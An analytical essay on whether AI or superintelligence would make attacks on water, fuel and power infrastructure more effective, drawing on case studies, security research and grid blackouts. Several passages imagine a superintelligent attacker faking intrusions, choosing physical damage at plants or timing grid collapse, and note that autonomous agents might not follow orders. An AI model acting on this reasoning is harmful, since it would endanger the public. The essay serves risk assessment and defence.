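Supermarket refrigerators are a simpler target than a water plant. In 2026, hackers remotely raised the temperature of hundreds of them in Europe, in some cases to 49 degrees Celsius, and spoiled the food, according to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*. US officials believe Iranian hackers did this too. The hackers presumably meant to spoil the food, in which case they achieved a chosen physical effect at hundreds of places. They needed almost no understanding of the process, because everyone knows that food spoils in a warm refrigerator. The difficulty of causing a chosen physical effect depends heavily on how complicated the equipment is.

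A reported attack on a British power plant could be more serious, but the public evidence is thin. In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down the plant for four days in July. The UK government confirmed an incident at what it called "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times (2026). Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* attributes the four-day shutdown and the link to Iran to newspaper reports. SecurityWeek found that other newspapers' stories largely relied on the Telegraph's account, so they aren't independent confirmation.

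The official description also doesn't establish whether the plant had a gas turbine, which would affect how dangerous the attack was. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Greig that an attacker who reached the main controls of a turbine or boiler would pose a greater safety risk. He also mentioned reports that the attackers got in through an unsecured PLC, which may not have been connected to the main controls. Nobody has reported damage to the plant's machinery.

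If the newspapers are right, the plant was offline far longer than any customer was without power in the Ukrainian blackouts. Yet no customer lost power, because the plant was small and other generators could easily cover for it. The outage was a minor fault for the grid, though it may have been a serious loss for the plant's owner.

### The company that shut its own pipeline

Attackers can stop a service without reaching the equipment that provides it. In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to log in to the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The password was for an old remote-access account that didn't require a second proof of identity. The criminals encrypted business computers and demanded a ransom.

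The company itself shut down the pipeline, because managers didn't know how far the intruders had got and wanted to keep them away from the controls. Investigators later found no evidence that the intruders had reached the controls. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days, during which drivers rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of roughly $4.4 million.

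The public felt this attack much more than the blackouts in Ukraine, though the criminals had done none of the second-stage work. They didn't need to know how the valves worked, because the company's own staff closed them. A superintelligence that wanted only to interrupt a service could exploit the same caution, perhaps by leaving convincing signs of an intrusion that went no further than the office. But it would have much less control over what happened next, because the operator decides when it is safe to restart, and a company that has planned for this might run the pipeline with its office network disconnected.

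### Access without disruption

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China, has had access to American infrastructure for years without causing a known outage. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the group had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. The hackers typically got in through flaws in firewalls and other network equipment. They then used stolen logins and tools already on the victims' computers, which made them hard to tell from ordinary staff. China denies involvement.

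At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server with saved connections to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. The group overlaps with Voltzite, which Dragos moved up to stage two.

As with Havex, the group may have been able to cause an outage but held back because an attack would have revealed access that may be much more useful in a war. It may not, however, have been able to produce whatever effect it wanted at each site. After five years, an intruder might know a plant very well, or might have done little more than check that the stolen password still worked.

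Officials have made a similar claim about a recent intrusion at sea. According to NPR's November report, hackers may have compromised up to 50 commercial ships through known flaws in network equipment, then moved from the ships' office systems to their OT. A US official said the hackers "could have impacted" propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo systems, but gave no example of this happening. Some of these effects would be much harder to achieve than others. Someone who can reach a ship's controls may well be able to stop an engine, but to steer the ship into a particular bridge, they would also need to know how it handles, and the crew would have to fail to take over.

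### Where skill was not the bottleneck

Most of these attacks ended in access or disruption, and the physical effects the attackers chose were very simple. None came close to causing a large, lasting outage.

| Case | What the attackers needed | Highest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A stolen password | Disruption, through the company's own decision |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | An exposed controller | Disruption |
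| Muleshoe, 2024 | A way into the control screens | Disruption, or a simple chosen physical effect |
| US water systems, 2026 | Exposed controllers, often on cellular modems | Disruption at many sites |
| British generator, 2026 | Reportedly an unsecured controller | Disruption, reportedly for four days |
| European refrigerators, 2026 | Remote control of the temperature | A simple chosen physical effect |
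| Volt Typhoon, and the ships of 2026 | Flaws in network equipment | Access |

Greater intelligence can't add much where ordinary hackers already succeed. If they can break into 90 of 100 badly protected plants, a superintelligence could break into at most ten more. If the same hackers can break into only two of 100 well-protected plants, a superintelligence might break into as many as 98 more. The badly protected plants are in more danger today, but an increase in AI skill would raise the danger more at the well-protected ones.

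Better basic security would be well worth having because it would stop many attackers altogether, though intelligence would matter more in the attacks that remained. EPA notes that the improvements often involve changes in procedure rather than expensive equipment. A utility can take a PLC off the internet without waiting for the slow patching of industrial equipment. Even a superintelligence could not then connect to the PLC directly and would have to find another route, such as the engineer's laptop or the maintenance contractor.

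Even at badly protected plants, a more capable attacker could do more after getting in. Whoever changed the addresses of the water controllers may not have known which pumps would stop and which tanks would flood. The hackers in the earlier campaign copied project files, and an AI could read files from a hundred plants in the time a person needs to read those from one. Where the files had clear labels, it could identify the controllers that ran pumps, work out how each pump would respond to a lost signal, and then choose whether to drain a tank or flood it.

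## What comparative research says about effort, control and defence

A single attack can fail because of one wrong address, which tells us little about the next attack. Scholars of international conflict have therefore compared operations to see what attackers usually have to give up and what success requires. Because they studied human teams, we have to ask whether each constraint they found comes from a shortage of skilled labour, which AI could end, or from something that would hold back any attacker.

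### Speed, intensity and control

Planting a spy in an enemy ministry and hacking a power company are both forms of subversion, according to Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). In each case the attacker secretly gets inside a system and turns it against its owner. This is cheap, because the victim's own equipment does the damage. But the attacker has to learn how the system works and avoid discovery, and can cause only the effects that the system allows. Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that these demands force a trade-off between three things:

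- **Speed** is how quickly an operation gets from its first preparations to its effect.
- **Intensity** is how badly the operation affects each target, and how many targets it affects.
- **Control** is how far the attacker commands the target system and determines what happens as a result.

An attacker who hurries has less time for reconnaissance and makes more mistakes. Breaking into more systems gives more victims a chance to notice. An attacker who wants a precise result has to study each target for longer, and probably has to settle for fewer of them. Maschmeyer thinks attackers can maximise at most two of speed, scale and precision, unless they are both unusually skilled and unusually lucky.

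He tested this on five operations against Ukraine, four of which investigators attribute to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. He chose Ukraine because he expected the trade-off to be weakest there. Russia is a leading cyber power, many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology, and Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions.

| Operation | Preparation | Intensity | Control |
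|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | One target, but central to a national election | Staff restored the system from backups before voting day |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people lost power | Staff restored power within six hours |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Potentially lasting damage to equipment | The damaging part failed, and power was back in 75 minutes |
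| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | An estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | It didn't spread by itself and did little collateral damage |

NotPetya and BadRabbit make the most useful comparison because they shared most of their code. Sandworm hid NotPetya in an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software, and it then copied itself from machine to machine and destroyed their data. NotPetya cut Ukraine's economic output that year by about 0.5 percent and is the only one of the five operations that Maschmeyer credits with a measurable effect on the balance of power. But Sandworm seems to have underestimated how far it would spread. It hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft, and the United States responded to the attack with sanctions. For BadRabbit, Sandworm made the damage reversible and relied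 on victims to click on a fake software update. BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare as NotPetya and achieved almost nothing.

The preparation times are weaker evidence than they look. The 31 months for the Kyiv attack include the 19 months the same group had already spent on the 2015 attack. The later operation was more ambitious but took only another 12 months, which suggests that attackers who build on earlier work can improve in more than one respect at once. BadRabbit is also an odd example of good control, since about 65 percent of its victims were in Russia. Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of the five cases tested his prediction that increasing speed alone would reduce both intensity and control, and he calls for research on a larger set.

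He also judges success by political results. By this standard NotPetya did little for Russia, because Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union. An attacker that only wanted to do harm might be satisfied with half a million ruined computers and not care where else the program spread. It would lose little by giving up control, and NotPetya shows that an attack can then be both fast and intense. But this works only for disruption. Producing a chosen physical effect requires control by definition, so the trade-off would still apply to an attacker who wanted the wrong dose of chlorine to reach a particular town.

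Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, argued that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors in judging cyber operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If secrecy causes the trilemma, an attacker who has to stay hidden for an hour should be much less constrained than one who has to stay hidden for a year.

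### Whether AI would loosen the trade-off

Bahrami and colleagues make the best case that an AI would ease the trilemma between speed, intensity and control. They argue that the trilemma exists because managing all three at once is too complex for human teams. An AI could adapt to each target, and so stay precise while moving quickly through many of them. A small change to a victim's software or settings can also break an attacker's foothold months before the attacker wants to use it. Human operators can't check hundreds of footholds every day, but an AI could check them continuously and keep several routes into each network. Victims normally patch a flaw once it has been exploited, but this would matter less to an attacker that kept finding new ones.

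Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether AI would abolish the trade-off or only move its limits outward. The second seems more likely, given the odds of staying hidden in many networks at once. If each network has an independent 0.05 percent chance of discovering an intruder on any day, an intruder who spends 200 days in 10 networks has about a 37 percent chance of staying hidden (0.9995^2000). An intruder who needs only 20 days can be in 100 networks with the same chance. Working ten times faster therefore allows ten times the scale at the same risk, but adding more networks would still make discovery more likely. The gain also disappears if the intruder has to spend those 200 days waiting for a maintenance outage.

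Bahrami and colleagues cite attacks on Iran, which they attribute to Israel, as evidence that attackers can already combine intensity with control. In October 2021, malware disabled about 80 percent of the country's roughly 4,300 petrol stations. Two years later, after Iran had time to improve its defences, a second attack disabled about 70 percent, and the attackers said they deliberately left the rest working. In June 2022, attackers got into the controllers of a steel mill in Khuzestan and caused a spill of molten steel that started a fire. They reportedly watched the mill's cameras first to check that nobody was on the floor.

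If this account is right, the steel mill attackers clearly chose a physical effect and produced it with much more control than anything in Maschmeyer's table. But it doesn't show that they were fast. Bahrami and colleagues infer that the attackers knew the mill's industrial process deeply, and that those behind the first petrol station attack had planted their access well in advance. The trilemma allows for a strong, precise effect after slow preparation. The evidence that AI was involved is also indirect. They argue that tracking footholds across so many Iranian industries would exceed human capacity, but the attacks of 2021 and 2022 came before language models had much hacking ability.

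In 2021, Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers keep control of very large operations by mapping networks for them. He thought it would also help defenders detect intruders, so the trilemma would probably survive. He also argued that attackers can lose control of whatever they send in, as when a spy defects or a worm spreads further than its author meant. This applies to AI agents in particular, since a government that used autonomous agents to escape the trilemma would have to trust them to follow orders.

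### What an attack costs, and the organisation it needs

*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) argues that turning a flaw into a working weapon was so complicated that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people think. Lindsay concludes that cyber capabilities tend to add slightly to the power that strong states already have over weak ones. Many people had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Stuxnet, believing that computers had given weak states a cheap way to hurt strong ones.

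Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) found that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that sabotaging machinery is often more expensive than preventing the sabotage, as summarised in a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. The figures are rough because no government has published Stuxnet's budget. Lindsay has since come to see Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns, according to the notice for a talk at the Hertie School in Berlin. If that view is right, Stuxnet's cost is even harder to isolate, because the same agents, tools and knowledge may have served other operations.

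Slayton also points out that an attack's value to the attacker matters as well as its cost. A state might spend more on an attack than its victim loses if it values the result enough, and a two-year delay to a nuclear programme might be worth far more to the attackers than the broken centrifuges were to Iran. Cheap AI labour would also make less valuable targets worth attacking. Suppose programmers and analysts account for 60 percent of the cost of an attack, and test equipment and human agents for the rest. An AI that did the programming and analysis for almost nothing would cut the total by more than half, but the attacker would still have to pay for the agents and a replica of the machinery.

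She attributes the apparent advantage of attackers mainly to their relatively simple goals and to defenders' poor management. Some American water utilities, for example, had exposed modems that were missing from their records. If she is right, AI might help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have more bad management to correct. An AI could keep a complete inventory of a utility's devices and flag every default password. But a utility too disorganised to keep a list of its modems may also be slow to adopt the AI.

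In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets reaches a similar view of organisation from the attackers' side. He asks why states that set up military cyber commands so often struggle to carry out operations. He divides what they need into five elements and considers people the most important. A command needs translators, analysts, lawyers and managers as well as skilled hackers, and has to keep them once they are trained. Infrastructure, another of the five, includes the servers from which a team runs an operation and the cyber ranges on which it practises.

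| Element | What AI could supply | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| People | Programmers, translators and analysts, copied as needed | Someone inside the plant |
| Exploits | New ones to replace those that defenders patch | A flaw in the one device that matters |
| Tools | Malware written for each target | Proof that it works on the real equipment |
| Infrastructure | Rented or hijacked servers, and simulated networks for practice | Physical replicas of unusual machinery |
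| Organisation | Copies that share their notes and never resign | Assurance that every copy follows the plan |

AI would ease Smeets's main constraint, the shortage of skilled people, more than any other constraint in this research. A state may need years to train a good operator, who can then leave for a better-paid job, while an AI developer can copy a good model in minutes. If this shortage is what keeps most states from mounting serious attacks, many more states could soon mount them. A state that already has excellent people would gain less, and would sooner be limited by whatever is missing from the last column.

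### When both sides search harder

Defenders would get the same labour as attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that scholars lean towards thinking cyberspace favours attackers but have not reached a consensus. Lohn leaves that question open. He collects nine arguments for an offensive advantage, nine for a defensive one, and dozens of claims about the character of cyber conflict, and asks how AI would affect each. He finds that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, and that the field has too many parts for a single answer.

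We can analyse the search for software flaws more precisely. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They compare the problem to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because invaders can walk round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border gives much more than double the protection.

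In their model a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds *D* and repairs them all. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*.

The table shows the result for ten flaws when both sides put in equal effort. The last column gives the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day if each side finds exactly the stated number of flaws.

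| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Expected zero-days for the attacker | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender, because it leaves fewer flaws that only the attacker has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated search for flaws to follow this pattern, favouring attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run if the tools become good enough.

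The last column is less comforting, because an attacker who needs only one flaw is as well placed when both sides have found nine as when both have found one. The defender becomes safe only after finding the last flaw. In practice an intrusion usually needs several flaws or passwords in a row, so reducing the number of flaws still helps. But against an attacker who needs only one, the defender could take a long time to become safe.

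Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their basic model that programmers add no new flaws during the search, and that the attacker and defender find the same flaws only by chance. More overlap would help the defender, who would then fix more of the flaws the attacker had found. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might increase this overlap, since two copies of the same program are more likely to find the same flaw than two people with different habits.

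This would no longer hold if only the attacker had a superintelligence. If the defender's tools can't detect one of the ten flaws however long they run, the defender can never reach the bottom row of the table, and an attacker with better tools still has a way in. How fast defenders' tools improve relative to the attacker's may therefore matter more than how much either side searches.

### How long a flaw stays secret

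The best data on how often different people find the same software flaw come from the RAND Corporation. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, a flaw became publicly known 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter became known within about 1.5 years, and another quarter took more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stockpile. Building a working exploit took a median of 22 days, so about three weeks' work could give an attacker a tool that remained usable for years.

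These figures describe one group's collection, which may have held unusually obscure flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the study the most sophisticated of its kind but not conclusive. Still, it supports the view that searching for flaws gave defenders in that period little protection, because they rarely found the ones attackers held.

AI search could change both numbers. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year, an attacker could expect about 75 percent of a stockpile of vulnerabilities to remain secret after five years. If defenders' AI tools raised the rate to 40 percent, only about 8 percent would remain secret, and the stockpile would lose most of its value. Anthropic's model found a flaw in OpenBSD after 27 years, which suggests that even very old vulnerabilities can no longer be relied on to stay secret.

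The attacker could make up for this by finding new flaws faster. In a steady state, the number of secret flaws an attacker holds is the number found each year multiplied by their average life. An attacker who finds ten a year, with an average life of 6.9 years, holds 69. If AI made discovery ten times faster and cut the average life to a tenth, the attacker would find 100 a year, lasting about eight months on average, and would still hold 69.

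Such a stock would suit someone breaking into an office, who needs an exploit that works today, better than someone preparing to manipulate a plant. The second attacker may need the same access for a year, and would have to keep replacing exploits as defenders found the flaws behind them. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to manage this kind of replacement. It would probably make the attacker easier to detect, because each new break-in is another chance to be noticed.

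### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders have begun using AI to find software flaws. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Bahrami and colleagues report that the systems found 86 percent of these flaws, up from 37 percent a year earlier, and repaired 68 percent. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. The flaw was patched 48 hours after detection.

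Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and SQLite has unusually capable maintainers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a broader test. In April 2026 the company gave selected technology firms and maintainers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws before attackers had similar tools. At the time, Anthropic said maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. That count was very early, and maintainers need time to confirm a flaw and repair it without breaking something else, but it shows that flaws can be found much faster than they are repaired.

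A smaller British trial did better, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the code their departments publish openly. They made 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, not counting the time staff spent checking them. One serious flaw was in the automation attached to the published code of an important digital service. An outsider could have posted a specially written comment on the code-sharing website GitHub to run commands in that automation and perhaps steal the access tokens it used. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

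Some of the findings were already known or covered by other safeguards. The teams struggled most with deciding which ones mattered, because the models produced candidates far faster than people could check them. One team had successive AI agents challenge each other's conclusions before a person looked at the result. The Coordination Centre also reports that, with well-designed tasks, many models near the frontier scanned code about as well as the most advanced ones. This is encouraging for defenders who can't get the newest model, but it applies equally to attackers, who could have searched the same public code for the same £13,000.

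The departments could repair their own code as soon as they understood the problem, but the imagined water plant has to wait for the PLC's vendor to supply a patch and then for an outage to install it. If the plant installs updates once a year, a patch released at a random time waits about 183 days on average. If AI cuts the time the vendor needs to find and fix the flaw from 60 days to two, the total delay falls from about 243 days to 185, a reduction of less than a quarter.

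Faster patching elsewhere could make the plant less secure for a while. When a vendor publishes a patch, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. This once took skill and patience, but an AI may be able to do it quickly and write the exploit too. A plant that updates once a year would then run with each flaw for half a year, on average, after the vendor's patch had in effect disclosed it.

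In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If the plant installs repairs for only a quarter of those flaws, the attacker can use any unrepaired flaw it finds, even if the defender knows about it. The expected number of usable flaws is then about 4.4 when each side has found five of the ten, and 7.5 when each has found all ten. In this version of the model, more searching by both sides eventually favours the defender only if the plant installs repairs for more than half of the flaws the defender finds.

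AI could help get patches installed as well as find the flaws they fix. A vendor could use it to test a patch against thousands of simulated plant configurations, which might persuade operators to install the patch at the next small outage instead of the next big one. Plants also have protection that doesn't depend on patches, such as a firewall rule that blocks the vulnerable service.

Faster search and faster patching would not help much with older controllers that accept commands without a password. These controllers are working as designed, so there may be no patch to install, and the plant has to shield or replace them. If a utility replaces its controllers every 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, the average controller will stay in use for another seven and a half years.

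## How far damage could spread and how fast service could be restored

An attacker who broke into every outdated controller in a country still might not be able to keep its power off for long. That would depend on how far failures spread beyond the equipment the attacker reached and how quickly people could repair the damage. The electricity grid is the best place to study both, because its parts are so closely connected that a fault in one region can black out another within seconds, and because water plants, fuel pumps and hospitals depend on it.

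### How a grid stays up and how it fails

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generators have to produce as much as customers are using at every moment. All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, at 60 cycles a second in the Americas and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls then raise output until the frequency recovers.

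*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) describes the main safety rule for power grids, N-1, which requires a grid to keep serving everyone after losing any one generator or transmission line. Suppose three lines feed a city, each carrying 60 megawatts (MW) with a limit of 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the city keeps its full supply. If two fail together, the last line would have to carry 180, which is well over its limit.

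A protective relay disconnects an overloaded line before it is damaged. The power it carried shifts to other lines, which may then overload and be disconnected too, in what is called a cascade. A cascade can cause a blackout even when every relay works correctly. To stop one early, grids use automatic load shedding, which cuts off preselected groups of customers (never hospitals) when the frequency drops too low.

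On 14 August 2003, a cascading grid failure left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. A joint US and Canadian inquiry traced it to Ohio, where alarm software had failed without the operators realising and three high-voltage lines, all carrying less than their rated load, had sagged into overgrown trees. Most of the collapse that followed took about seven minutes.

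The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was even faster. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructs it in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Voltages had been fluctuating since mid-morning. Then 355 MW of generation in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, and within 20 seconds two larger losses brought the total to about 2,000 MW, roughly 8 percent of Spain's demand, which the trade site Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW. Some of the lost plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, the lines linking Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

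Load shedding, which cuts off customers to reduce demand, started in both countries but couldn't stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Reducing the load on lines tends to raise their voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but staff had to connect them manually. At 12:32, about 42 percent of the reactors' capacity was still unconnected, and there wasn't time to connect it.

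Hackers caused neither blackout, but the two cases suggest that if a grid is already in trouble, an attacker could black out all of it by disabling a small part. An attacker can't control problems like overgrown trees, but an AI that had been reading the operators' measurements for months might recognise when the grid was vulnerable. It might also find kinds of collapse that the automatic defences don't cover. ENTSO-E says Europe had never had an overvoltage blackout like the Iberian one before.

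### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few plants that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric dams, in a process called a black start. Each plant feeds a small "island" of the grid, and operators add customers a block at a time so that supply and demand stay matched. They then synchronise the islands and connect them. If a neighbouring grid still has power, they can also use it to restore power inwards from the border.

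Spain restarted its grid using both power from abroad and plants that could start without outside power. The grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) says its first substation came back at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, with power from France. Hydroelectric plants in Spain and Portugal began black starts, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. Some early attempts failed and several lines kept disconnecting, but Spain had eight separately powered islands running by 15:30, Power Peak Digest reports. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 percent of demand. A report from the German university FAU (2025) estimates that the blackout affected about 60 million people, and says gas plants, hydroelectric plants and the links to France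 and Morocco were crucial to the recovery.

Restoring service in 2003 took two to three days for most customers and up to four days in parts of the United States. In both cases, though, operators were restarting machines that still worked.

### Commands that break machines

In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security ran a test at Idaho National Laboratory to see whether commands alone could wreck a diesel generator. Waltman says in *Aurora*, an article based on released government files, that the generator weighed 27 tons and the three-minute test took almost a year to plan. The team opened the circuit breaker connecting the generator to the grid, let the generator drift out of step, and closed the breaker again. The grid then wrenched the generator back into step.

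Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, reports that the machinery took more than a dozen of these jolts, with twisting forces up to five times normal. They damaged both the engine and the generator, and the engine was beyond repair. The test is good evidence that an attacker who controls a breaker can destroy expensive equipment without touching it.

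The Aurora test is weaker evidence that an attacker would get that far. Grids commonly use a synchronism check, which prevents a breaker from closing unless the two sides are in step. The team had switched this off as part of the simulated attack. Zeller, an engineer at a company that makes relays, adds that the generator had no vibration limits or protection against overspeeding. A real attacker would also have to pick the right breaker, get past the relay's passwords, and change its settings without operators noticing the alert. But an attacker could use breakers elsewhere on the grid. Joe Weiss, a consultant who has long pressed utilities to act on Aurora, points out in Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* that the laboratory used only the generator's own breaker, to protect the rest of its grid.

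Greater intelligence would help with most of these obstacles, since finding passwords and working out which breaker matters mostly require reading and inference. It would help less against one remedy Zeller describes, a second relay that supervises the first and has no communications connection. Like the stand-alone chlorine meter at the imagined water plant, the second relay can't be reprogrammed remotely.

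### Fifty generators and nine substations

*Business Blackout* (2015), a joint report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical Aurora attack on a much larger scale. The attackers spread malware through more than 100 power plant control sites in the north-eastern United States. Protective relays block the attack at 57 percent of these sites, but the attackers still gain control of more than 70 generators. On a July day they damage 50 of them in quick succession, which removes about 18,000 MW, roughly a tenth of peak demand in the two targeted regions. The grid collapses, and 93 million people lose power.

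| Version of the scenario | Generators damaged | Time to restore 90 percent | Cost to the US economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | $243 billion |
| Longer outage | 50 | 3 weeks | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | $1,024 billion |

The standard and longer versions damage the same number of generators, but their restoration times differ by a week, so those times don't depend only on the number of repairs. The Cambridge team designed the three versions to roughly match the capacity losses that accidents or weather might cause once in 50, 100 and 200 years. In the scenario, much of the delay comes from companies refusing to reconnect their generators until they know what destroyed the others.

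Critics disagree about whether this is too pessimistic or too optimistic. In Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report*, Weiss argues that if 50 generators were damaged, recovery within even a few weeks would be very unlikely. Repairs could take many months, and an Aurora attack would damage transformers too. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a tentative analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls it very plausible that operators could restore power within 24 hours using reserves and undamaged plants. To prolong the outage, the attackers would have to make operators afraid to reconnect.

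Weiss is probably right about the repairs, but a grid can run without all its generators. The two regions have 676 generators above 100 MW, so more than nine in ten would survive the standard attack. Once operators had restarted the grid, they would be short of power on hot afternoons but might have enough overnight. Months of rolling blackouts are therefore more plausible than a total blackout lasting months, unless the attack also destroyed the transformers that connect the surviving plants to cities.

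*Business Blackout* gives reasons to doubt that such an attack could spread without limit. Most damaged generators would be repairable, and plants differ in equipment and software. The attack also has to happen all at once, because if generators failed one after another over several days, operators would see the pattern after two or three failures and take the rest safely offline. An AI would find this coordination much easier than a human team would, but it would still need working access to dozens of plants on the same day.

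In March 2014, the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates US transmission. According to the analysis, losing nine key substations, out of about 55,000, on a very hot day could black out the country from coast to coast, possibly for weeks or months.

The commission never published the full analysis, so outsiders can't check how it modelled the cascade or the recovery. The US mainland has three largely separate grids, so a national blackout would require all three to collapse. The analysis was also about physical attacks, after gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a Californian substation in 2013. The local utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, although repairs took almost a month. Hackers who only opened the breakers at nine substations might start the same cascade, but crews could close the breakers again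 once they had made the equipment safe. The estimate of weeks or months therefore applies to hackers only if they can also destroy the equipment they switch off.

### Hacked air conditioners

Attackers may be able to disturb a grid without entering any utility's network. In the 2018 paper *BlackIoT*, Saleh Soltan and two colleagues at Princeton simulated an attacker switching on a huge number of hijacked internet-connected heaters and air conditioners at once. According to Dark Reading's *Electrical Grid Attack via IoT Devices Successfully Simulated*, this bypasses the grid's SCADA systems and targets household equipment, which is much less protected.

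In a small model of the western US grid, a 30 percent jump in demand disconnected every generator. In a model of the Polish grid, a 1 percent jump, equal to the demand from about 210,000 air conditioners, set off 263 line failures that affected 86 percent of demand. A companion paper, *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018), likewise says these attacks can destabilize the grid's frequency and cause widespread cascading failures.

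Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a detailed model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. A 1 percent jump in demand, which they equate to about 822,000 air conditioners, lowered the grid's frequency from 60 to about 59.9 cycles a second before it settled. Their most powerful attacks, with more than 8 million air conditioners, could split the grid into islands and force it to cut off some customers, but none caused a total blackout.

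Their results differ from Soltan's mainly because they modelled the grid's defences in more detail:

- **Load shedding.** On a nine-point test grid, they raised demand by 15 percent. Without load shedding, the frequency fell below 58 and every generator disconnected. With it, the grid cut 5 percent of demand at 59.3 and a total of 15 percent by 58.9. The frequency recovered and every generator stayed on.
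- **Time.** Soltan's model removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity. In Huang's, a relay waits, and it waits less when the overload is worse. Load shedding can relieve the line in the meantime.
- **Feedback.** Soltan's team studied the first seconds and the later flow of power separately, on different model grids. Huang's team fed the result of each stage into the other.

Huang's model is more realistic, but it may understate the risk to the grid. Its line relays start timing only when the current passes twice the line's rated limit. With the paper's formula and settings, a line at three times its limit disconnects in about 0.9 seconds, while one at 1.9 times its limit stays in service indefinitely. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an overloaded line sags and might touch a tree, but say this isn't necessarily an immediate danger. The 2003 cascade started when lines carrying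 well under twice their limits sagged into trees. The Iberian blackout is another reason for caution, because load shedding failed there.

The number of devices needed is uncertain too. Huang and colleagues assume about one kilowatt per air conditioner, while Dark Reading gives 1.5 to 5 kilowatts for such appliances. At Dark Reading's ratings, the 1 percent attack would take between about 165,000 and 550,000 devices. Huang and colleagues also assume that the hacked appliances are spread evenly. An attacker who knew which lines were weak could switch on only the appliances that would overload them, but this requires site knowledge that Soltan's attacker did not need.

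The studies offer little support for the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* that hacked thermostats could burn out transformers. They examined whether the grid would stay connected, and in Huang's version the grid's protection systems mostly disconnected equipment before it failed.

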